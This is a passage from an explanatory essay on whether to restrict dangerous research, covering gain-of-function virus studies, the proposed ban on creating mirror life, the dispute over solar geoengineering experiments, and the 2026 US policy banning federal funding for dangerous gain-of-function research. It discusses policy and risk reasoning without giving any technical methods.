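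The same comparison helps with newer cases. In 2018 scientists at the University of Alberta reported that they had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, and said that the work could lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. According to Rozell, critics replied that a safe vaccine already existed and that there was no market for another. If so, the experiment contributed little to vaccines, however valuable a smallpox vaccine is. The critics also feared that the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate.

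Sometimes no safer study will answer the question. Funders then have to decide how much the answer is worth, and reviewers can't avoid that decision by suggesting a safer study that answers a different question.

### When do rejections add up?

Lipsitch and Inglesby said that they strongly supported research on dangerous pathogens, and that nearly all of it could be done with little or no risk of an epidemic. They objected to a particular method and product, and wanted the money to go to other work on the same diseases. When the US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, the National Institutes of Health had more than 250 active projects with influenza, SARS, MERS or coronavirus in their titles, and the pause affected 18 of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby expected that some of the 18 might restart after a risk assessment.

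A series of such objections can still amount to a broader claim. Suppose scientists could study a problem in five ways, worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and the more valuable methods are also more dangerous. A committee rejects the best method, noting that the next is worth 80, so only 20 is lost. It later rejects that one too, losing another 20. After five such decisions, nobody is studying the problem and the whole 100 is lost, though each decision lost only 20. The committee has in effect made a sufficiency claim, that the answer is not worth the danger of finding it, without having to defend it.

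This is the same mistake as approving laboratories one at a time without adding up the risk. To avoid both mistakes, someone has to look at the whole line of research and count all the laboratory-years on one side and all the lost alternatives on the other.

The number of proposals rejected does not by itself reliably show how broad an objection to research is. A funder could turn down a hundred proposals to make flu viruses more contagious, all for the same narrow reason, and still be willing to fund the rest of virology. But rejecting even one proposal because its results might one day help somebody do harm could imply a very broad claim, since Stich showed that this reason applies to almost any research. Critics who want to keep their objection narrow should therefore be able to describe an experiment on the same question that they would approve, and should support it when somebody proposes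 it. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that many speakers at a meeting in January 2016 made a similar request, asking the US advisory board for specific examples of experiments that scientists should and should not do.

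## Should some research be ruled out before it begins?

An advisory board considered the ferret experiments only after researchers had made the viruses. In two other fields, scientists have proposed limits years before anyone could do the harm they feared. In December 2024, 38 researchers wrote in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody yet knows how to make. Nearly three years earlier, a group of scholars had asked governments to rule out solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight away. Both groups wanted to restrict some of the research as well as the final product.

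### What is mirror life?

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on earth relies almost entirely on one form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, and its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. Molecules in the body work by fitting together, and a mirror molecule often doesn't fit. The body's enzymes therefore have trouble breaking mirror molecules down, which makes them promising as drugs because a dose lasts longer.

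*Mirror life* would consist entirely of mirror molecules. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain that it could never evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Somebody would have to build it. Chemists can already make some large mirror molecules, but nobody has built even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away. In November 2026, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues estimated ten to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*.

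### Why some of its supporters turned against it

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. The foundation awarded two grants that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the meeting, told the science writer Stephen Ornes that everybody there had thought the idea was cool, but that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had attended.

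*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how the doubts spread. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began investigating the dangers with money from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists the same thing, and none of them could reassure him. In late 2023 and early 2024 a larger group asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding.

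One of these experts, the immunologist Timothy Hand, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he thought about the step before that, in which some cells have to detect the invader with receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed. If these receptors miss a mirror bacterium, the later defences may hardly start.

In their 2024 paper, Adamala and colleagues applied the same reasoning to other species. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. It might not clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Animals and plants might be vulnerable too. Outside the body, viruses and predators keep ordinary bacteria in check, but many could not infect or digest mirror bacteria. The team could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would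 spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

They doubted that precautions would be enough. Scientists could design the bacteria to need a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and somebody else could make a version without it. New drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

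The benefits seemed small by comparison. Mirror bacteria might be used to make mirror drugs, but chemists can already make mirror molecules without them. Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed comparing flu research with what safer work could achieve. By that test, mirror bacteria would add little and could do enormous harm.

Most of the authors say they were sceptical at first, and several had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. People who argue against their own plans deserve some extra credence. But there is no mirror bacterium to test, so their argument is still a prediction from how mirror molecules behave. Also, biologists who remained unconvinced would not have signed the paper.

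### What they would still allow

Adamala and colleagues recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and said funders should state that they will not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins, which would bring a mirror cell much closer. They proposed no new restrictions on other work with mirror molecules, and said most research on building ordinary cells should continue.

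They even suggested new research into how the immune system reacts to individual mirror molecules and how to detect mirror bacteria, all of which could be done without making the bacteria or their most important precursors. They would change their minds if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

### Is the danger real, and is it too early to act?

Some scientists doubt that a mirror bacterium would be so dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, because these drugs don't depend on handedness. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says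 that a few antibiotics might work but most would not. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well.

The evidence conflicts partly because it comes from different molecules. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, points out that bacteria also carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness is less uniform, so a whole mirror bacterium might alert the immune system more than its proteins would. Measuring proteins alone therefore can't settle the question. But even if Perrin and Ellington are probably right, there is little reason to make mirror bacteria,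 because the expected benefit is so small. If there were even a 5 per cent chance that they were wrong, the danger would far outweigh that benefit.

Zhu (2025) mainly objects that limits on research would come too early. His team took nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium has hundreds to thousands of components, some of which nobody has yet characterised. He compares such limits to banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city. He argues that if possibilities this remote justified a moratorium, chemistry, physics and computer science would need precautionary rules too.

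Stich made a similar point about remote catastrophes in the debate over recombinant DNA. This is a good objection to restricting a whole field, but Adamala and colleagues are not proposing that. The comparison with alternating current is also weak, because electricity promised enormous benefits and a city that regretted installing it could have switched it off.

Zhu himself says it should be uncontroversial to prohibit creating anything, mirror or not, that could endanger health or the environment. He would wait to regulate until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he thinks there would still be time to write rules, and scientists would know more by then. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the Science paper, told BBC Science Focus that it is a mistake to draw the line "just before the final bad outcome", because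 even a small step over it would put the world at risk. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) adds that countries take a long time to agree on technical rules, and that progress may be faster than expected.

Much of the remaining dispute concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Adamala would stop research short of a mirror ribosome, because she thinks the path from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu's laboratory has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. He says it could produce mirror drugs much faster than chemists can, but would make only short chains and small proteins, so it would be far from able to support a living cell. Both have a stake in the answer. Zhu's own work is at issue, and he declared competing interests in his article, while Adamala has publicly committed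 herself to the warning. Ellington's view may be more informative, because he ranks mirror life about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity but still suggested at a workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

### Official positions on mirror life

Officials have mostly accepted the distinction between mirror molecules and mirror organisms. In January 2025, experts at a British round table warned that a ban on everything called "mirror life" could end useful work on drugs and materials, according to a UK government note (2025). Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings. Scientists discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September.

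Participants at a workshop in Washington at the end of September still disagreed on much about mirror organisms. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists points that individual participants made, without endorsing them. One said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and another said it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. Others asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, and whether some might already exist there unnoticed.

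In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines. Ornes reports that UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies have said they will not fund research leading to them. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's main public research funder did less, only adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

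In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story from *Science*, reported that no government had yet passed a law banning their creation, and that some scientists still thought a ban was premature.

### The proposal to rule out solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering could cool the planet in several ways. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) lists brightening clouds over the sea, making the ground more reflective and putting mirrors in space. Most of the dispute is about putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. Volcanoes can do the same, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

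The particles would not reduce the greenhouse gases that cause the warming, and they fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them for as long as the gases remained. If they were offsetting a degree of warming and the programme suddenly stopped, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, giving farmers and wildlife little time to adapt.

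In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, and more than 500 academics later signed an open letter in support. Governments that joined would promise never to deploy the technology and to oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international bodies. They would also ban outdoor experiments and refuse to fund the technology's development or grant patents for it. Biermann and colleagues said the agreement would not prohibit climate research as such.

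They gave three reasons. They argued that the risks to rainfall and food supplies are poorly understood and can never be fully known. They feared that hopes of a technical solution would weaken the will to cut emissions. They also thought that no existing institution could fairly control how much the planet is cooled, so a few powerful countries would probably decide for everyone.

### Could research itself do harm?

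The claim that research weakens the will to cut emissions is a prediction about how people will behave. Suppose the research has a 20 per cent chance of helping the world through a climate emergency, and this help would prevent damage worth 100. The expected benefit is 20. If governments relaxed their emissions cuts because of the research, it would still be worth doing if this caused extra damage of 10, but not if it caused extra damage of 30.

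Nobody has a good estimate of that damage. In 2016 the economist Christine Merk and colleagues published an experiment that gave more than 650 Germans the chance to spend money on reducing carbon emissions. Those who had first learned about stratospheric particles spent more than the others, apparently because the idea alarmed them. This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that learning about the particles makes people less willing to cut emissions. But a government facing an election, or an oil company facing a carbon tax, has stronger reasons to welcome an excuse for delay than a participant in an experiment.

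Critics also fear that research makes deployment more likely, because it creates experts, companies and patent holders who gain if the technology goes ahead. Stardust Solutions, a start-up that is developing its own particles, raised $60 million in 2025 and hopes to sell the technology to governments. But supporters of public research argue that if public scientists stay out of the field, governments will have to rely on people who are trying to sell them the technology.

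Supporters of the research mainly argue that ignorance would be riskier in an emergency. If a country began to spray particles after a heatwave that killed a million people, its neighbours would need to know how this would affect their rainfall, and whether stopping it suddenly would be worse than letting it continue. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended spending $100 million to $200 million on research over five years, with "exit ramps" for ending the programme if the technology proved unworkable or too dangerous. In 2023 more than 60 scientists called for research in an open letter, while stressing that they did not support deployment.

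The emergency argument is stronger for some studies than for others. A government could use better forecasts of regional rainfall to argue against spraying as easily as for it, whereas a better nozzle is mainly useful to someone who wants to spray. Biermann and colleagues similarly object to developing the technology but not to climate research, although computer models of stratospheric particles belong to both.

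### A balloon over Sweden

The best-known dispute about an outdoor experiment concerned a very small one called SCoPEx (the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment). Harvard researchers planned to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up and release at most 2 kilograms of a mineral dust such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. Instruments on the balloon would then measure how the particles spread and reacted with the air.

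Harvard researchers planned to test the balloon's equipment in northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups objected that the technology was dangerous, that it would give polluters an excuse to delay cutting emissions, and that nobody had consulted them. The project's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had talked to people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without ever releasing any particles.

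Two kilograms of chalk dust would not have hurt anyone, so the objectors' case depended entirely on what the experiment might lead to. This was a weak case against the balloon flight, since cancelling one flight does little to stop a technology that others can develop. Their complaint about consultation was stronger, because people can reasonably want a say in whether a technology that would affect the whole world is first tested over their land, even if the test itself is safe.

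### Funding and bans for solar geoengineering

Governments entered 2026 with opposing policies on research into cooling the climate. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to such research in 2025, including a few small outdoor experiments. In one, scientists planned to carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere on a balloon and bring it back down. The British government said it did not support deployment.

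Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering, after an American start-up released balloons there without permission. Tennessee banned it in 2024 and Florida in 2025, though some supporters of those laws were responding to a conspiracy theory that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. African environment ministers have called for a non-use agreement. In December 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment but would let responsible research continue.

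### The two cases side by side

| | Mirror life | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of harm do critics fear? | Physical: infections and ecological damage | Mostly political from research; both physical and political from deployment |
| Could people reverse it? | Probably not, once mirror bacteria had spread | Particles fall out within two years, but the hidden warming returns, and carbon dioxide from delayed cuts stays for centuries |
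| Can safer research answer the same questions? | Largely, by testing separate mirror molecules | Partly, with computer models and data from volcanoes |
| How far do experts agree? | Widely on not creating it; less on the size of the danger or where to draw the line | Widely against deploying it now; deeply divided over research |
| What evidence would lift the limit? | Compelling evidence that mirror organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous | The 2022 proposal sets no test; its reasoning would require at least fair global control |

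The only completely realistic test of mirror life or stratospheric particles is the release that people fear. Nobody can be certain how a mirror bacterium would behave in the wild without releasing one. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues argued that nobody could fully test stratospheric particles without deploying them, because the effects of a small release would be lost in ordinary variations in the weather. Supporters of research therefore can't promise that it will prove either technology safe. But research can reveal a danger early, and for mirror life it could also suggest that the danger is much smaller than it now seems.

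The case for an early limit is stronger for mirror life than for solar geoengineering. A laboratory's mistake with mirror life could do the damage directly, nobody could undo it, and safer research would provide nearly all the benefits. The harm from studying solar geoengineering depends on how politicians respond, so it is more like the harm Kitcher worried research on inequality might do than the harm from an escaped virus. Political safeguards might limit it. For example, a government could set its emissions targets in law before funding any research on cooling.

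The limit Adamala and colleagues propose would also be easier to lift than the one Biermann and colleagues propose. Adamala and colleagues say what kind of evidence would change their minds, and scientists can start looking for it now. If Biermann and colleagues are right that the risks of solar geoengineering can never be fully known, no amount of research could satisfy that objection. A fairer system of global government might answer their political objection, but scientific research could not create one.

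### Does either proposal depend on knowing enough?

Both groups think that people know enough to avoid a particular course of action, even if they know very little about what would happen if they took it. Neither claims that scientific knowledge is complete. Adamala and colleagues call their own analysis "necessarily uncertain", and Biermann and colleagues make the limits of knowledge part of their argument.

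Both groups mention benefits, but they are making hazard claims. Someone making a sufficiency claim would have to drop the objection if the research proved more useful than expected, and neither group offers to do so. Adamala and colleagues ask for evidence about the danger, while Biermann and colleagues object to the way governments would behave, however well the particles worked. Each claim concerns one product and the steps towards it, so neither is a reason to stop studying immunology or the climate.

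Both proposals create a need for more research. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for research on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, or which antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, without making anything close to a mirror bacterium. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported progress towards detecting mirror life. A country that agreed not to use solar geoengineering would still need to know whether others were keeping the agreement. US government scientists already use balloons to measure the normal level of particles in the stratosphere, which would help them notice if somebody began adding more.

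Some of this protective research could also bring the danger closer. Zhu suggests that mirror enzymes might one day find and break down mirror molecules in the environment, but making those enzymes would also improve chemists' ability to make large mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues accept that the limits on research can't be set permanently, and they recommend reviewing them regularly as the science advances.

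## How do dual-use review frameworks decide what may go ahead?

Scientists have agreed on very few experiments that nobody should do. For most research that looks dangerous, somebody has to decide case by case, and the decision can depend on the review procedure as well as on the experiment. The United States has issued five policies on this since 2012. Under the first four, officials could in principle approve any experiment if they thought its benefits and precautions good enough. The fifth, issued in July 2026, bars federal funding for an entire category of research.

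### How the US rules developed

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Existing rules mostly controlled who could keep dangerous organisms, but the committee looked at what scientists did with them. It described seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen to spread, and wanted experts to review these experiments before they began. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces later US policies back to this report and to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which considered the ferret papers.

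The Fink report only gave advice, but in March 2012, during the dispute over the H5N1 studies, the government turned part of it into a rule. Agencies had to check whether the projects they funded could produce any of seven effects in 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a similar duty. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, told the institutions it supported to set up standing review committees by September 2015. Projects covered by these policies could usually continue with a plan for reducing their risks.

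The funding pause of October 2014 reversed that default. The virus experiments it covered could get no new money until the government had decided how to judge them, which took three years. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services put it into practice that December. A panel at the department then had to review work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous before an agency could fund it. The panel had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for much the same comparison. But the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to send it to the panel, and only a handful were ever sent.

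In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replaced the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies with a single one. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the new policy put dual-use research and enhanced pathogens under one review process for the first time. According to COGR, an association of US research institutions, the policy also covered more research and gave institutions more responsibilities. Scientists had to assess their work when they applied for funding, and NIH told them to keep assessing it throughout the project.

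Gillum and colleagues asked 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff about the new policy at a workshop in October 2024. They supported its aims but found the wording "very nebulous", and expected two institutions to interpret the same rule in opposite ways. One participant said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". The organisers chose whom to invite, so the workshop can't show how common these complaints were, but people in these jobs would have had to carry out the policy.

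On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 US policy on dual-use research was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and to suspend it in the United States. It also gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took 441 days.

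### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The US Government policy of 20 July 2026 bars federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research*, which has to meet two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- a pathogen or toxin becomes more harmful;
- immunity or vaccines work less well against it;
- it resists treatment or becomes harder to detect;
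- it survives longer or spreads more easily;
- it can infect different species or tissues;
- people, animals or plants become more vulnerable to it;
- scientists recreate one that was eradicated or extinct.

The research must also be the kind that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning serious damage to something like public health, farming, the economy or the environment. The government gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. It also counts information hazards among these consequences.

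The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, which led to a review only for 15 listed pathogens and toxins. The new policy has no such list, and the outcomes can now lead to a refusal. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move to a risk-based approach, centred on what the research could lead to. The policy defines a biological agent so broadly that it includes any microbe that spoils food, such as bread mould. A study that made bread mould spread faster would produce one of the seven outcomes, and only the condition about serious consequences keeps it out of the banned category. Whether a study is banned therefore depends largely on how people interpret that condition.

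A footnote in the government's policy includes the creation of mirror organisms under the outcome of making an agent more harmful. The policy does not mention mirror molecules, or the complete sets of mirror genes and proteins that Adamala and colleagues wanted nobody to make. A team that made such a set as a step towards a mirror organism would presumably lose its funding, but it is less clear what would happen if the team had another purpose.

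The policy also covers *potential DGOF research*, which "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund it after a review. The policy counts an outcome as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't have to be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible doesn't count if they think it highly unlikely. This avoids the mistake that Stich found in the recombinant DNA debate, where people argued from the bare possibility of a catastrophe.

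The government did not define "substantial risk", the threshold that separates the research it bans from the research it reviews. If experts think an experiment has a 10 per cent chance of making a bacterium resistant to a drug, they would probably call that risk non-trivial, but the policy doesn't make clear whether it is also substantial.

A test of likelihood can also miss the worst dangers. An experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to 10 million deaths has an expected toll of 10,000, compared with 500 for one with an even chance of leading to 1,000 deaths. Experts might well call the first outcome highly unlikely, and the more dangerous experiment could then escape review.

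Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Scientists may use software to design new biological agents, but the policy applies as soon as they propose to make one. The exemption makes sense for accidents, because a computer file can't infect anyone, but less sense for misuse, because a design could be an information hazard. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence.

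### Following a proposal

Suppose a microbiologist wants NIH funding to study how a pneumonia-causing bacterium adapts to a new antibiotic. Before she applies, she has to decide whether the work is DGOF research, potential DGOF research or neither, and confirm her answer in writing. If she thinks it may be DGOF or potential DGOF research, she and her institution's review committee prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members who understand the science and have no conflict of interest. A designated official at the institution certifies that her application is accurate.

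NIH checks the researcher's answer and can disagree. If NIH wants to fund the study and considers it potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, she and the committee write a full assessment of the risks and benefits, with a plan to ensure that the work does not become DGOF research. She might have to change the experiment, limit who can enter the laboratory, or warn a journal before submitting a paper.

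NIH then sends these documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, security and law enforcement. The panel should normally send NIH a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 if the work is urgent because of a declared emergency or national security. NIH then decides whether the work may go ahead.

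If NIH funds the study, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the microbiologist is following the plan. If the work ever looks as if it may be DGOF research, she has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The panel may be less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, some of its members will be government officials, and the policy does not make clear whether an agency could fund a study against the panel's advice. But it should work better than the 2017 arrangement, because an agency can no longer withhold a project from the panel by deciding that it does not need a review. The panel is allowed to audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research, but it will probably audit far fewer, because NIH alone receives tens of thousands of applications a year.

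The rules for potential DGOF research also seem to contradict one another. Agencies may fund it after a review, but under the government's definition, the risk plan must not be a means of carrying out either DGOF research or potential DGOF research. If reviewers take this literally, they can approve such a study only after changing it into a different one. The microbiologist might have to promise that her bacterium will not become resistant, even though she proposed the study to find out whether it would.

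### The penalties

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose her current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. This can happen if she lies about her project or fails to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research. The government may treat her violation as her institution's too. Institutions also have to agree that compliance affects whether the government will pay them. Violations can therefore fall under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for money.

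Such penalties discourage carelessness, but they can also discourage useful work. Suppose a study is worth 1 to the microbiologist's laboratory, and five years without federal money would cost it 20. If p is the chance that officials later decide she classified the study wrongly and punish her for it, her expected loss is 20p. The study is worth proposing only if

20p < 1,

so a chance of more than 5 per cent is enough to put her off. The value of the study to patients does not enter her calculation. She can reduce the chance of a penalty by reporting the study as potential DGOF research, but then she has to do more paperwork and wait for the panel. In either case she has a reason to avoid anything doubtful.

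### A weighing inside a prohibition

The policy's main table lists DGOF research as prohibited. But a footnote to the definition adds that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". The government repeated the footnote in its list of definitions, so it is unlikely to be a mistake.

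The footnote could change which studies the government bans. Suppose a study that makes a virus more resistant to an antiviral drug is expected to save 1,000 lives through a better drug and cause 100 deaths through accidents. If classification depends only on the seven outcomes and the possible consequences, the study is DGOF research and cannot receive federal money. If classification also depends on the benefits, the study may not be DGOF research.

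The policy also does not make clear who should do the weighing. The panel reviews potential DGOF research to confirm that it is not DGOF research, but there is no procedure for approving research that is. Even the faster review for emergencies offers no exemption from the ban. The weighing would therefore have to happen when somebody classifies the study, and the researcher does that first. A confident researcher could cite the footnote to describe a dangerous experiment as vaccine research, while the table and the penalties could lead a cautious one to give up a useful study. The ferret experiments were meant to produce two of the seven outcomes, but their supporters also said they would help officials choose which vaccines to prepare.

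The US Government's case against DGOF research is a sufficiency claim, which a large enough benefit would defeat. The reason it gives is that in some clear cases the benefits "do not outweigh the potential risks", and its summary of the policy describes the banned research as having the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". Its declaration that the research should not happen "in any circumstance" sounds like a hazard claim, which would hold whatever the research might reveal. The footnote lets the benefits of vaccines and drugs defeat the claim, but not other benefits, such as knowing which wild viruses to watch.

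### The missed or unreported deadlines

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review panel, 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, and 180 days to adapt the rules to their own work. Counted from 20 July, the first two deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November 2026. But the White House did not release the policy until 28 July, and the translated news story that Huxiu republished gives 26 October for the panel, 90 days after the release.

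It is unclear whether the government met the October or November deadline. No list of panel members or final NIH guidance seems to have appeared by early December. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged research as paused.

NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ties the suspended projects to these deadlines, so any delay could prolong the suspension. NIH will lift it and process the projects under the new policy only when both the guidance and the panel exist. Until then, nobody can clear the suspended projects, even those that are harmless.

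### Forty suspended projects

In June 2025, NIH announced in *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* how it would carry out the executive order. It suspended 40 projects that year, about half of which involve experiments on tuberculosis. According to Huxiu, it has since suspended at least a few more.

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so experts don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. A supporter of the suspensions could reply that a strain resistant to every drug would be a disaster even if it spread slowly, and that might justify stopping a particular tuberculosis experiment. But it can't justify suspending some of the other projects, which study the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and don't work directly with pathogens.

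Some mistakes of this kind are inevitable when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 projects are dangerous, and that officials spot 18 of them but also flag 2 per cent of the harmless ones. They will flag about 218 projects, of which only 8 per cent are dangerous. Officials may reasonably accept this if somebody then looks at the 218 more closely and quickly releases the harmless ones. The government suspended projects in 2025 without such a second stage, and more than a year later the projects were still waiting for one.

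### Supporters and critics

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya explained his reasons for the policy in a newspaper article. Nextgov reports that he based it on three principles: some kinds of research are too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how well they do so. According to Huxiu, he also argued that funding agencies would no longer be able to judge their own projects. This is a good argument for an outside panel, given how few projects the agencies sent for review after 2017. In his official statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) also asked scientists to consider the risks and benefits of every experiment, including those outside the high-risk categories.

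Another advantage of a ban is that people cannot avoid it by promising benefits. The promised benefits of the ferret experiments were hard to estimate beforehand and, according to Adam and colleagues, had not appeared five years later. But the footnote removes much of this advantage, because researchers can still promise vaccines and drugs.

Marc Lipsitch has argued for tighter control of this research for more than a decade, so his doubts about the policy are hard to dismiss as self-interest. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The undefined term "substantial risk" and the footnote on medical benefit both support his view, since each can be read strictly or leniently.

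Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, was harsher, telling the same reporter that she thought the policy was intended "to put a chill on" all kinds of infectious disease research. The policy's wording is weak evidence of that intention, since it describes life sciences research as necessary and permits the development of vaccines and drugs. But a policy can have this effect without anyone intending it. Gronvall also pointed out, in Huxiu's account, that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. Researchers who plan to make a virus more contagious can easily comply by not doing so. The policy is hardest on those who might produce a banned outcome by accident and would face penalties for failing to notice.

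The American Society for Microbiology, which represents scientists whose funding is at stake, said the policy's broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should spend money on safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent or treat illness. Those measures would reduce accidents, but they would not stop somebody from misusing a published result.

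The policy's ban covers only dangerous gain-of-function studies, but some critics described it as broader. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control specialist Shahbaz Salehi objected to "completely ending funding for gain-of-function studies". Godbold and colleagues found that most papers that use the term have nothing to do with microbes. Another specialist, Brenna Doran, asked what gap a further committee would fill and who would choose its members. The panel is meant to take the decision about what needs review away from the agency that wants to fund the work. Her question about membership is a good one, because the policy requires the government to publish the members' names but hardly restricts whom it can appoint.

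### Two other models

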